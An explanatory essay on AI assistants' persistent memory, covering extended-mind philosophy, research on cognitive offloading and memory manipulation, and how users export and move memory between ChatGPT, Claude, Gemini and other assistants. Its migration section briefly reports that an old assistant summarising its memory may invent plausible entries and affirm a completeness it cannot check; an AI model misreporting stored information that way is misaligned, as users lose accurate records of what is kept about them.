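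Carter and Palermos conclude only that extended assault deserves serious consideration, and their argument covers only intentional harm. It would apply to a hacker who wiped the translator's glossary, but most of the losses described so far came from software faults, redesigns and closures. These are closer to negligence than to assault, but negligence can still injure someone, as when a surgeon carelessly damages a patient's memory.

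Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, challenges the premise about a special wrong. Calling the damage assault may just be a change of wording that follows from calling the device part of the mind. If it means more than that, Ruiz Rivera argues, it rests on the mistaken idea that the moral right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage. Burning down someone's house is much worse than a light slap, even though the fire is property damage and the slap is assault. The translator can therefore say that losing two years of work is serious without proving that the work was part of her mind.

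### Part of the mind or only a help to it

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that the first premise commits a "coupling-constitution fallacy", as Matilda Carter reports in *Relational equality for extended minds* (2025). The fallacy is to call something cognitive because it is attached to someone who thinks. Reading glasses, for example, affect what a person learns from a page, but the person does all the understanding.

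This charge is a bigger problem for Carter and Palermos than for Clark and Chalmers, who rely on the notebook's role, not just its connection to Otto. Carter and Palermos require continuous two-way interaction, in which the person changes the device, the device changes what the person does next, and so on. They argue that such a loop has properties that neither part has by itself and can't be separated into one part's inputs and the other's outputs. But two people deep in conversation also influence each other in a loop, and most of us would still say there are two minds.

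The two tests also differ on which parts of an assistant's memory belong to the user's mind. Carter and Palermos exclude a shopping list or the phone numbers stored on a SIM card, because looking something up does not create a feedback loop. The tests would probably classify the translator's stored information as follows.

| What the assistant holds | The four conditions for Otto's notebook | Continuous two-way interaction |
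|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's rule about "must" | A good candidate, since she stated it and relies on it | Doubtful, because it works like an entry on a list |
| The glossary | A good candidate, if she approved the pairs | Doubtful, because it is mostly for looking things up |
| "The Basel treatment" | A partial match, since she approved the edits but never wrote them all down | The best candidate, because it grew out of repeated drafts and corrections |
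| The inferred profile | A poor candidate, since she neither approved it nor consults it | Possible, because her edits shape the profile and the profile shapes the next draft |

Losing the glossary would be among the most harmful losses for her, yet the glossary does badly on the interaction test. So whether something is part of her mind is a poor guide to how much losing it would harm her.

The main alternative to the extended mind is the embedded view, which holds that a tool can strongly influence a mind but is never part of it. The choice affects blame as well as protection. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), Clowes, Smart and Heersmink imagine a recruiter, Janet, who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate. If the system is only a tool, the blame seems to fall on its developer, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions are hers. A translator who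 claims her assistant as part of her mind would likewise have to accept its mistakes as her own, such as putting "managing director" in the wrong contract.

Experiments can't currently settle the matter. *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative* (Cassinadri and Fasoli, 2023) explains that the extended and embedded views recognise the same outside mechanisms and differ only over whether to call them cognitive. On either view, the translator works better with her glossary than without it. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a proposal by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold to recognise "AI-extenders", systems so closely tied to a person's thinking that removing them takes away the abilities they added. A supporter of the embedded view would expect the same loss.

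According to Cassinadri and Fasoli, Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza try to break the tie on moral grounds, arguing that the extended view is preferable because the embedded view makes people who depend on tools look cognitively diminished. Cassinadri and Fasoli reject this argument. A moral tie-breaker would be especially awkward here because it could make the case circular. The memory would count as part of the user's mind because that view condemns erasure more strongly, and erasure would then be a special wrong because the memory is part of her mind.

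### Profiles the user never endorsed

Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, an assistant's memory may not be, because Otto wrote every entry himself. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a comparison of AI companions and assistants, found that some record only what the user said, while others also record their own conclusions about the user. Those conclusions may be wrong, and the user never confirmed them. One system, GAIA, doesn't count the assistant's own claims as evidence, so that its guesses are not recorded as facts about the user. A user has arguably endorsed many of GAIA's entries, but not the conclusions in a typical inferred profile.

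*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial AI agents, distinguishes visible memory from internal memory that may stay hidden from users, so a user may never have consciously accepted some of what an assistant stores about her. Brains also hold much that nobody consciously accepted, and Clark and Chalmers were themselves doubtful about requiring conscious endorsement for information to count as part of the mind. Without that requirement, however, it is hard to say why an assistant's profile of a user is part of her mind and not just a file about her, like a doctor's notes.

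Unreliable access also weakens the case for treating an assistant's memory as part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers say they would be more reluctant to credit someone with a belief if retrieving it were difficult and only sometimes worked. Assistants still fail to retrieve some of what they have stored, so a frequently used client rule might pass this test, but an obscure reason in an old transcript might not.

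### A store that someone else can rewrite

Someone could also steal or alter Otto's notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility doesn't mean she has no beliefs. But an assistant's memory is altered as part of its normal operation. ChatGPT, for example, keeps revising its memory of the user through a background process. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with persistent memory, found that public interfaces show less about how to reverse a change or where a derived memory came from than about basic memory controls.

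It is as if the shop that sold Otto his notebook could send someone each night to tidy it, usually for the better. This shared control doesn't refute the argument, because none of the four conditions requires Otto to have sole control. If he keeps consulting and trusting the notebook, it is more natural to conclude that the shop has a great deal of power over his mind than that the notebook was never really his memory. Shared control does, however, make relying on such a notebook look unwise.

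Clark shares some of this worry. New Scientist reports his concern that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services are vulnerable if those services become unavailable. In a 2025 discussion summarised in *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued that AI systems can in principle be part of an extended mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that ensure delegating improves their thinking.

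This advice is hard to combine with automatic trust. A translator who checks every term against her own records is treating the assistant as a source, so when it forgets, she has a weaker claim to have lost part of her mind than a translator who never checks. She could instead test the assistant thoroughly at first and trust it afterwards, as people do with a new colleague. But that works only while the assistant stays much the same, and she would need to test it again if its memory changed in the background.

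### Dependence without the metaphysics

The translator can have a serious complaint even if her mind is entirely inside her head. Matilda Carter argues that people have an interest in surroundings that help them do the thinking their valued activities require, whether or not those surroundings are part of the mind. When Carter broke her smartwatch on a door frame, her life got worse for a while because the watch helped her keep track of appointments. When the social network Bebo closed, she lost a way to remember what she had posted as a teenager, but this made little difference to her.

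Heersmink (2015), in *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement*, reports the philosopher Neil Levy's claim that what matters about a tool is its effect on what a person can do, regardless of whether it is part of the mind or only supports it. Heersmink agrees that effects matter but thinks the distinction does too, since the effects are typically stronger when people depend more on a tool and are more closely integrated with it. He proposes that a tool deserves more moral protection as dependence and integration increase, with no sharp threshold. For example, people with Alzheimer's disease may label their doors and keep captioned photographs of relatives in view, so moving these people out of their homes reduces what they can remember.

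A sliding scale is also more practical for assistants. Clowes and colleagues point out that a cloud company can't know which stored information is part of someone's mind without monitoring how that person uses it, which would invade the privacy the company was trying to protect. A provider would do better to start by safeguarding everyone's memory. Ruiz Rivera likewise argues that the extended mind isn't a reliable basis for legal protections.

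The metaphysics could still make a difference in one kind of case. Matilda Carter cites Farina and Lavazza's view that genuine extension of the mind raises ethical questions of its own. She argues that people also have an interest in mental authenticity, meaning that their minds should not contain things they would deeply reject on reflection. Her example is a hypnotist who implants a harmless preference for strawberry ice cream in someone who would feel alienated from it. If outside stores can be part of the mind, this interest covers them too.

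Suppose a provider's software changes the translator's profile from "wants doubtful passages first" to "wants a clean draft first", and her work improves. She has lost no useful support, but if the profile is part of her mind and she would reject the change, the provider has interfered with who she is. She could also object that the provider changed how she works without asking, whether or not the profile is part of her mind.

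### Four hard cases

A diary that its owner filled 20 years ago and has not opened since fails the test of constant availability, even though she endorsed every word. Many people would still think burning it worse than destroying a new laptop. One reason, which Heersmink describes, is that on some accounts a person's identity consists partly of the story of their past, and photographs or souvenirs can hold part of that story. A diary or an old chat about a father's stroke can do the same. The argument from Otto's notebook doesn't cover such losses because it concerns information that people use to guide their actions.

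Suppose someone edits Otto's notebook overnight, changing "53rd" to "51st". Clark and Chalmers hold that if he had written "51st" himself by mistake, he would believe the museum was there. They leave open whether he believes an entry that someone else planted. Either way, he walks to the wrong street, and he would be better off with a blank page, which would make him ask. The same goes for the translator if an update replaces "chief executive" with "managing director". A silent rewrite can therefore do more harm than erasure, even though nothing appears to be missing.

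In another case, **an assistant forgets everything from March** and keeps the rest. Inga doesn't lose her beliefs when she is asleep or drunk, so a short outage that ends with March restored would not count as losing part of a mind. A permanent gap would be more like partial amnesia. How bad it is depends on what March contained, which might be 40 recipes or the chats in which the translator worked out "the Basel treatment". People also forget most of any given month without anyone wronging them. Inga has a complaint against the provider if it could reasonably have prevented the loss, or knew about the gap and didn't tell her.

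The last case is **a user who has never read her stored profile**. Clark and Chalmers ask, without answering, whether someone believes the contents of a page before reading it. The translator may never read her profile, because the assistant uses it and she sees only the drafts. If the provider deletes it, her drafts get worse but she loses no belief. The loss is more like losing a habit, since people can rely on habits they don't know they have. But a profile can also contain a description she would reject, such as a supposed fear of failure, and she might be glad to lose it. She has to read the profile to find out, and she will then have endorsed whatever she decides to keep.

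## How relying on shared memory changes what people remember themselves

How much a user loses when an assistant forgets depends partly on how much she remembers herself. If the translator knew all her clients' rules by heart, she could replace a lost copy with little more than some typing. But people tend not to learn what they believe they can look up. For the same reason, the 1985 theory predicted that a widower would fail to take in the kinds of information his wife used to keep.

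Psychologists call this behaviour cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce what one must remember or work out. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* gives the examples of putting a doctor's appointment in a phone calendar and setting an alarm for a cake in the oven. Offloading can weaken a person's memory of what they hand over, but it can also free them to learn something else. It can also leave them with a wrong idea of how much they know. A user whose memory of her clients' rules has weakened needs a backup copy, but she is unlikely to make one if she thinks she still knows the rules.

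### Saved files and the failed replication

Daniel Wegner, who had proposed the theory of transactive memory, later tested whether it applied to computers with Betsy Sparrow and Jenny Liu in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). Participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another of the four experiments, the computer put each statement in a named folder. Participants remembered about half of the folders but only about a quarter of the statements, much as people in couples remember which partner knows something instead of remembering it themselves.

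The paper's first experiment is the one that failed to replicate. It tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or hard questions and then named the colours of printed words. After hard questions they were slower on words like "Google", as if the meaning had distracted them. A large replication project found no such effect in 2018, and Sparrow objected that its design differed from hers. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, followed her comments more closely and analysed data from 89 people. After hard questions, they took about as long on internet words (821 milliseconds) as on other words (825 milliseconds).

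This failure doesn't affect the result about saved files, which came from a different experiment. Later researchers have reproduced that result, but only when practice trials had shown participants that the computer saved their work.

Gong and Yang's 2024 meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory*, combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles and found a moderate average effect. The average is hard to interpret because the outcomes included brain scans and people's confidence in their own intelligence as well as recall. Individual results ranged from a sizeable effect in the opposite direction to one several times the size psychologists usually call large. Gong and Yang also found weaker effects in people who already knew more, so an experienced translator might lose less than a beginner.

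### Expecting a list that never appears

In the experiments in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* (Kelly and Risko, 2022), participants typed out four lists of 20 words at their own pace. When tested on the first three lists, they could look at what they had typed. They got nearly everything right and learned to trust that they would have the lists. They could not look at the fourth list during its test. Half of them knew this before they started studying it, and the other half found out only at the test.

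| Fourth list | Expected to have the list | Knew they would not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled, first experiment (90 people) | 24% | 47% |
| Words recalled, repeat experiment (110 people) | 26% | 43% |
| Used a memory strategy, first experiment | 40% | 82% |
| Used a memory strategy, repeat experiment | 27% | 55% |

People who knew they would not have the list made more effort to memorize the words, for instance by linking them into a story. They also spent longer on each word than they had on the third list. These differences explained only part of the gap in recall. Kelly and Risko suggest that the surprise of finding the list gone may itself interfere with remembering. *The benefits and potential costs of cognitive offloading* (2025), a review, also reports that people who unexpectedly lose their notes do worse than people who relied on memory from the start.

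A warning helped these participants because it came before they studied the words. If the translator's provider tells her in June that it will switch off memory in July, she can start learning new client rules right away. But the warning won't help her remember the rules from the previous two years, so she needs a copy of those.

Offloading doesn't weaken memory for everything equally. According to Kelly and Risko, earlier experiments found that people still remembered striking items and the general theme of a list, but lost more of the exact wording. Memory for the theme may also weaken somewhat. In *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025) used a list of items from categories such as fruit, and report that people processed both the items and the links between them less well. The translator might remember that the Hamburg firm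 is fussy about verbs but not which verb it wants, and she needs the exact word for a contract.

Studies of photography come a little closer to working life than word-list experiments do, because they test memory for things people saw without trying to learn them. In *The cost of saving* (Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman, 2025), 38 students looked at 45 artworks, believing that the study was about how people experience art. Twenty minutes later they had to pick each work out from two similar ones. They got 78% right for works they had only looked at, 65% for those they had photographed with a tablet and 63% for those they had photographed with their own phones. In a second study, they did worse on works they had screenshotted (54%) than on those they had photographed (63%) or only looked at (76%). Pressing a few keys takes less attention than aiming a camera, so distraction can't be the main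 cause of the memory loss.

Relying on the saved copy may not fully explain why taking photographs impairs memory. Lurie and colleagues cite an experiment in which it did so even when people deleted the photographs immediately. It is therefore hard to say what the photography studies imply for an AI assistant, which usually saves things without the user pressing anything.

### What people gain by letting go

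A translator who trusts her assistant to remember the Hamburg rules can put them out of her mind while she works on a museum catalogue. In *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, Stone and Storm tested this kind of benefit with 20 students. Each student studied a file of ten words, saved it or closed it without saving, and then studied a second file. They recalled 43% of the second file's words if they had saved the first, and 33% if they had not. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, a further experiment with 48 students confirmed the benefit, but it disappeared when students thought the saved file might not be there later. It also disappeared when the first file was too short to interfere with the second.

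These were small studies of short lists, but broader evidence indicates that offloading helps with the task at hand. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, reviewed research on calendars, alarms and other reminders and concluded that they are highly effective. *Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) found that offloading also makes people perform more alike. But Setionago (2026), in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, reports new research suggesting that reminders can deprive people of chances to learn to remember unaided.

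Storing information on a computer helps or harms people only if they trust the computer to keep it. People who doubt that a file will be kept go on remembering its contents themselves, so they gain nothing from saving it and lose little if it disappears. The worst system to rely on is one that works well enough to earn trust and then fails, as an assistant that retrieves most but not all things correctly does.

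### Changes that people fail to notice

If people remember less of what they have stored, they should also be worse at spotting when someone has altered it. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), 72 students heard four lists of words and typed each one into a file. After each list, they counted backwards for 30 seconds with the screen off, then got the file back and wrote down the words they had heard. On the last list, a researcher secretly added a word to the file while the screen was off.

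All 72 students copied out the added word, though 19 of them gave it a confidence rating of zero. When the word was in the middle of the list, students were on average 79% confident that it had been there all along. Only 28% of these students could pick it out after being told that the list might contain an added word, compared with 53% when the added word came first.

A second experiment tested whether the false entry would enter people's own memories. Forty students went through the same procedure and then took a surprise test without the file. They identified the word added to the file as part of the original list 60% of the time, compared with 66% for words that had been on the list and 2.5% for new words.

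These words were unrelated, so a wrong one was unlikely to stand out. The translator would probably notice if her assistant called the Hamburg firm a bakery, but when software condenses or updates a profile, its mistakes tend to be plausible. If "chief executive" became "managing director" in her stored rules, she might accept the new version and later remember having chosen it, which would leave her unable to correct the record from memory.

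### Mistaking stored knowledge for one's own

In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on how searching the internet affects people's judgment of their own knowledge. They asked some participants to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others to manage without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as the weather, without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although what they had looked up didn't help with the new questions. They seem to have counted their access to the internet as part of what they knew.

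In eight experiments with 1,917 people, Adrian Ward found that participants who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory (*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own*, 2021). They also wrongly predicted that they would do better on a later test without the internet. Ward argues that online search is so quick that people don't notice where their own knowledge stops. When he slowed the search results down, the overconfidence faded.

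An assistant with persistent memory is even quicker, because it can apply a rule without being asked. The translator sees a correct draft and may take it as proof that she knows the client well. But she may not feel that she knows a rule she never sees, whereas Ward's participants had read the answers. Neither set of experiments involved stored information about the participants themselves, so it remains a guess whether such an assistant would make people overestimate what they know.

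### What chatbots do to learning

Studies of generative AI have found both gains and losses. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), one of the best designed, found a gain. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which students could use AI for this work, and nobody could use it on the tests.

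| Average test score | AI forbidden | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after studying | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| One week later | 50.0% | 53.9% |

The students who could use AI also wrote better essays a week later without it. Most had asked it to explain concepts, and as a group they spent a little less of their time writing and more reading. The gains faded among those who simply had AI write for them. That last comparison is weak, because students chose how to use AI and probably fewer than ten used it this way.

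A school experiment gives stronger evidence in the same direction. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in high school mathematics. Students with an AI tool that would give them answers did better in practice than students without AI, but worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) puts these differences at 48% and 17%. A third group, whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers, did no worse on the exam than students without AI.

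Cash and colleagues describe a study in which people researched a topic with either AI or Google and then wrote advice to a friend from memory. The AI users spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less helpful advice. In *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025), people who had used neither ChatGPT nor Google retained the most from tasks that required them to combine, judge or create material.

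Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite research by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite an experiment in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse when tested without it. A translator with 20 years of experience may pick up good phrasing from an assistant's drafts, while a newcomer may never learn to produce it.

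*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, attracted the most attention of any study. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of the 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and the researchers warned of an accumulating "cognitive debt".

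The evidence for that debt is thin. Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which they switched between using ChatGPT and using no tools. Critics, including Miloš Stanković and colleagues in a published comment, have objected to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting. Lower brain activity is also expected when ChatGPT does part of the task, and it doesn't show lasting harm. The trouble with quoting is easier to interpret, since people have little reason to remember sentences they didn't compose. If the assistant wrote most of the edits that became "the Basel treatment", the translator may not be able to reconstruct them, even though she approved every one.

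### Evidence over months and years

Few studies cover more than a few weeks, but Rismanchian and colleagues analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to give to one. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. In unsupervised tests the odds rose sharply, which is hard to explain unless students were using AI.

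The 25% estimate is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. The data don't show which students used AI, and they compare successive groups of students rather than following the same students over time. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which runs the platform.

Cash and colleagues also describe a study of endoscopists, doctors who look for growths such as adenomas in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the tool. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

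People can lose particular skills without their memory getting worse in general. Cash and colleagues distinguish learned skills from basic abilities, such as the capacity to hold information in mind, and note that even deliberate training hardly changes basic abilities. They therefore expect offloading to erode mainly the skills that people hand over. A translator who can't recall her clients' rules, for example, has no reason to conclude that her memory is failing. Nobody yet knows what decades of offloading would do, or how it affects young children.

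### Facts, skills and a person's own life

Very little of this evidence concerns the kind of information that persistent memory holds.

| Evidence | What people had to remember or do unaided | Was it about their own life or work? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved files and typed lists | Trivia and unrelated words | No |
| Photographs and screenshots | Artworks seen about 20 minutes earlier | Their own experience, but one with no importance to them |
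| Classroom and platform studies of AI | Facts, essays and mathematics | No |
| Endoscopists and patent lawyers | Professional skills | Their own work, but not their memory of particular cases |
| The MIT essays | Sentences from an essay just written | Their own work, but only minutes old |

None of these studies tested whether people still know their own clients' rules, family dates or reasons for past decisions after an assistant has kept them for a year. There is reason to expect them to remember some of this. People remembered striking material well even when they expected to have a list, and the translator doesn't need to try to remember her father's stroke. The details most at risk are those that matter only occasionally and have to be exact. A year of use could also help her remember, because each time the assistant shows her a rule she has another chance to learn it.

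### When delegation becomes harmful dependence

Forgetting what an assistant stores is not harmful in itself. Hardly anyone would benefit from memorising 600 pairs of terms. It is more useful to ask whether the user could recover what the assistant does for her, how hard that would be, and whether she knows both answers.

| What the translator relies on | Could she recover it? | At what cost? | Does she know this? |
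|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's rule about "must" | Yes, by asking the firm | A slightly embarrassing phone call | Yes |
| The glossary | Mostly, from her finished translations | Perhaps several weeks | She knows it is long, but may never have estimated the work |
| The reason for "chief executive" | Perhaps, from old emails | An hour, or a client if the mistake gets out first | Probably not, if she has forgotten that there was a reason |
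| Skill at organising terminology | Yes, with practice | Months of slower work | Perhaps not, because the results have always looked good |

Leaving the Hamburg rule to the assistant is sensible delegation. Depending on it for the glossary is harmful, but saving a copy in a file would end that dependence. The reason for "chief executive" would take the least work to protect, but it is the most dangerous entry in the table because she doesn't know she depends on it.

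The harm also depends on when the loss happens. Several weeks of rebuilding would be a nuisance in a quiet month but a disaster three days before a deadline. Some people can't recover the lost ability at all. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, can't go back to remembering addresses, so telling him to use his notebook less would be absurd. He needs a second copy of it and someone else who knows where that copy is.

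Since people misjudge what they know, the translator should answer the last question with a test rather than by introspection. Every few months, she could write down what she expects to miss, then do one ordinary job with the assistant's memory paused. Anything that stops her and isn't on the list is a dependence she didn't know about. Some evidence suggests that people can learn to judge this better. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, found that five practice trials, which included predicting one's own performance, improved people's choices between using reminders and relying on memory.

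### Designs that keep the user's memory active

An assistant could ask the user for an answer before supplying its own. When a contract arrives for the client with the American parent company, it might ask her which title this client prefers, and show the stored rule only after she has tried to remember. The AI tutor in the school experiment also made students do part of the work, and it avoided the harm that ready answers caused. But an assistant that quizzed her about every rule would be unbearable, and she would no longer be free to think about something else, which is what made saving the rules useful.

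In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff measured this trade-off by having people copy a pattern on a tablet. When the researchers made it harder to look back at the original, participants did the task less well but remembered the pattern better in a surprise test. In another experiment, people who had to offload as much as possible, but knew that a memory test was coming, avoided almost all of the harm to their memory. People can apparently learn something if they intend to, even when they can look it up. The translator could therefore mark a few entries she wants to know herself, and the assistant would quiz her only on those.

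Other designs would help her notice changes. Students in Risko and colleagues' study spotted an added word more often at the top of a list than in the middle, so a memory page could put altered entries first, with the old wording next to the new. When the assistant applies a stored rule, it could also give the rule's source, such as "from your note of 3 March". Giving the source might counter the illusion Ward described by reminding her that the knowledge is in the record and not in her head. Nobody seems to have tested this with assistants.

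An assistant should handle reasons differently from rules. When the translator saves an exception, the assistant could ask her to type one sentence explaining it instead of writing the explanation for her. She would be more likely to remember a sentence she had written herself, and if she forgot it, the record would still contain her own reason rather than an explanation the software generated.

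## What can be exported and moved to another assistant

A user can protect herself by keeping a copy of what an assistant remembers for her. Export means getting a copy of one's data from a provider. Portability means being able to move that data to another provider in a form it can use. A folder of old chats on the translator's laptop is an export, but it is portable only if another assistant can read the chats and use them to choose "must" in the next Hamburg contract.

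### Four layers of an assistant's memory

How much a user can move depends on which layer it belongs to:

1. **Transcripts** hold the most detail, and most providers let users download them.
2. **Saved memories** take only a minute to copy, but each one omits the conversation behind it.
3. **The inferred profile** is harder to copy in full, because a user can take only as much of it as the provider shows her.
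4. **The way a particular model responds** includes how far it shortens a sentence and which passages it finds doubtful. This depends on the model's parameters as well as on the user's data, so no exported file contains it.

The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a non-profit that works with technology companies on moving data between services, sets similar limits. The principles in its *AI & Data Portability* cover personal data, including data that a service uses to customise its behaviour, but not training data or the model itself. By that standard, the translator could take the profile of her working style, even though she didn't write it.

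ChatGPT now relies more on a summary that it keeps revising, which has made it harder to tell saved memories from the profile. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user objects to this change and asks to pin exact entries so that the system can't rewrite or merge them. The user also asks for import and export or a version history. Pinned entries would keep the same wording in every export, even if the summary changed.

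### What each provider allows

The table covers personal accounts at the end of 2026.

| Assistant | What a user can take out | What a user can bring in |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A ZIP file with conversations in JSON (structured text that software can read), a viewer and other account data | Exported conversations, as reference material in a single chat |
| Claude | Conversations as a ZIP file; memory entries by copying the text | A pasted list, which Claude turns into memory entries |
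| Gemini | Activity records, through the Google Takeout download service | A pasted summary; a ZIP file of chats from another assistant |
| Copilot | Conversations as CSV files, which open in a spreadsheet | Pasted text; no import tool as of November 2025 |
| Meta AI | HTML or JSON files, once or on a schedule | Chat files from other services |

**ChatGPT's** export can take up to seven days to arrive, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, and a download link requested through the settings expires 24 hours after the user receives it. The export includes chat history and "other relevant account data," but the page doesn't mention memory, so the translator should also copy her memory page by hand. Business and Enterprise users can't export their data themselves.

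ChatGPT's support for importing data is more limited. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* explains that a user can upload an old conversation file to a new chat for ChatGPT to refer to, but this doesn't recreate the old chats. Memories and custom instructions don't transfer, even when one person owns both accounts.

**Claude's** memory is easier to copy. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* tells users to open it in the settings or ask Claude to write it out verbatim. The settings page is safer because it doesn't depend on Claude reproducing every entry correctly.

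**Gemini** has accepted both summaries and whole archives since March 2026, when *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced the tools. The launch excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The translator could not have used the tools at launch if she lived in the same country as her client in Hamburg, Zurich or London.

**Copilot** users can export their activity history from Microsoft's privacy dashboard, as Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* describes. Copilot keeps only the last 18 months of conversations, so an export can't include older ones. Worcester State University's *Exporting ChatGPT Data and Using it in Gemini and CoPilot* (2025) found no direct feature for importing old chats, and the first method it gives is to paste an old conversation into a new chat.

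Meta AI may take 30 days to email a download link, and the user then has four days to download the files. But Meta lets users send exports to an outside service at intervals they choose, which keeps the copy up to date. Neither Meta's export nor OpenAI's can recover chats the user has already deleted.

With most of these tools, users move the file between companies themselves. European data protection law also provides for direct transfers between companies, but the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that these remain rare and expresses doubt that technical difficulty is still a plausible excuse.

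### Uploading an archive

To move a complete chat history into Gemini, Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives roughly these steps:

1. The user requests an export from the old provider and waits for the download link.
2. She downloads the ZIP file.
3. She uploads it in Gemini's import settings, which accept up to five files a day of up to 5 GB each.
4. Within about a day, the old chats appear in her chat list with their own icon. She can search, continue or delete them.

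Only text transfers to the new assistant. Google's *Transfer your history to Gemini* says that project files and any images or files generated in the old app are not included. If the translator had kept her glossary as a spreadsheet in a project, she would have to upload it separately.

The importing software also has to read another company's format. Portable AI Memory's *Microsoft / Copilot*, a guide from a project that documents these formats, describes Copilot's export as a plain table with columns for the conversation, time, author and message. ChatGPT's conversations have a branching structure, according to Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*. A conversation branches when, for example, a user edits a question and gets a second answer. The importing software needs a rule for handling the abandoned version. MemoryPlugin, a service that stores memory outside the assistant, syncs only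 the active branch of conversations from the chatbot Grok. If the translator rejected three versions of a Basel paragraph, an import like this could leave out those versions, which show what she didn't want.

An archive is the fullest copy available, but the new assistant still has to find the right passage among thousands or write its own profile from them. It can fail at retrieval and summarising in the same ways the old one did.

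### Asking the old assistant for a summary

The other method takes a few minutes and needs no archive. Claude's version works like this:

1. The user copies a prompt from Claude's import screen.
2. She pastes it into the old assistant. The prompt asks for every stored memory and anything learned from past conversations, in her own words where possible and with dates where available.
3. The old assistant writes the list.
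4. She removes anything she doesn't want to move and pastes the rest into Claude.
5. Claude extracts what it considers the key information and stores it as separate entries, which she can review.

Two models therefore rewrite the material, and each can lose some of it. The old assistant answers the prompt from its stored memory and perhaps a few passages that a search returns, without rereading two years of chats. A request for everything doesn't closely match any one passage, so the search is unlikely to return an obscure exchange about the title "chief executive". The prompt ends by asking the assistant to confirm that the list is complete, but the assistant can't check the list against chats it hasn't read.

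Claude may then discard more of the imported information. Anthropic says Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep unrelated personal details. It also says imports are experimental and don't always succeed.

Entries can also change meaning when they are moved to another assistant. Sakul Learning's *Migrating Out of ChatGPT* (2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a memory export as a mixture that includes preferences, private facts, stale corrections and temporary commitments. An entry such as "No new work this week" that was true in March could become a permanent rule if it is moved without its date.

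The model may invent some entries. The prompt names headings such as family, location and goals, and a model with little information for one of them may fill it with a plausible guess. In the new assistant's memory, that guess looks like any other fact about the user, and the chat that would show it was a guess is in the old account. The result also depends on which model writes the list. Shanklin (2026), in *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, reports that a "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, produces a more thorough summary.

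Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much survives a move between two companies' assistants. The nearest figure is the 82.8% for ChatGPT's factual recall that Windows Report published from OpenAI's own tests. But those tests measured recall within one product, and writing down everything at once is probably harder than recalling a fact when it is needed. The losses also multiply:

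$$\text{share that arrives} = \text{share the old assistant writes} \times \text{share the new one keeps}$$

If, hypothetically, the old assistant exported 83% of what it had stored and the new one kept 90% of that, about 75% would arrive. To test this properly, researchers would plant a few hundred known facts in one assistant, move them to another, and count how many arrived correct, altered or missing. They would also count any facts in the new assistant that nobody had planted.

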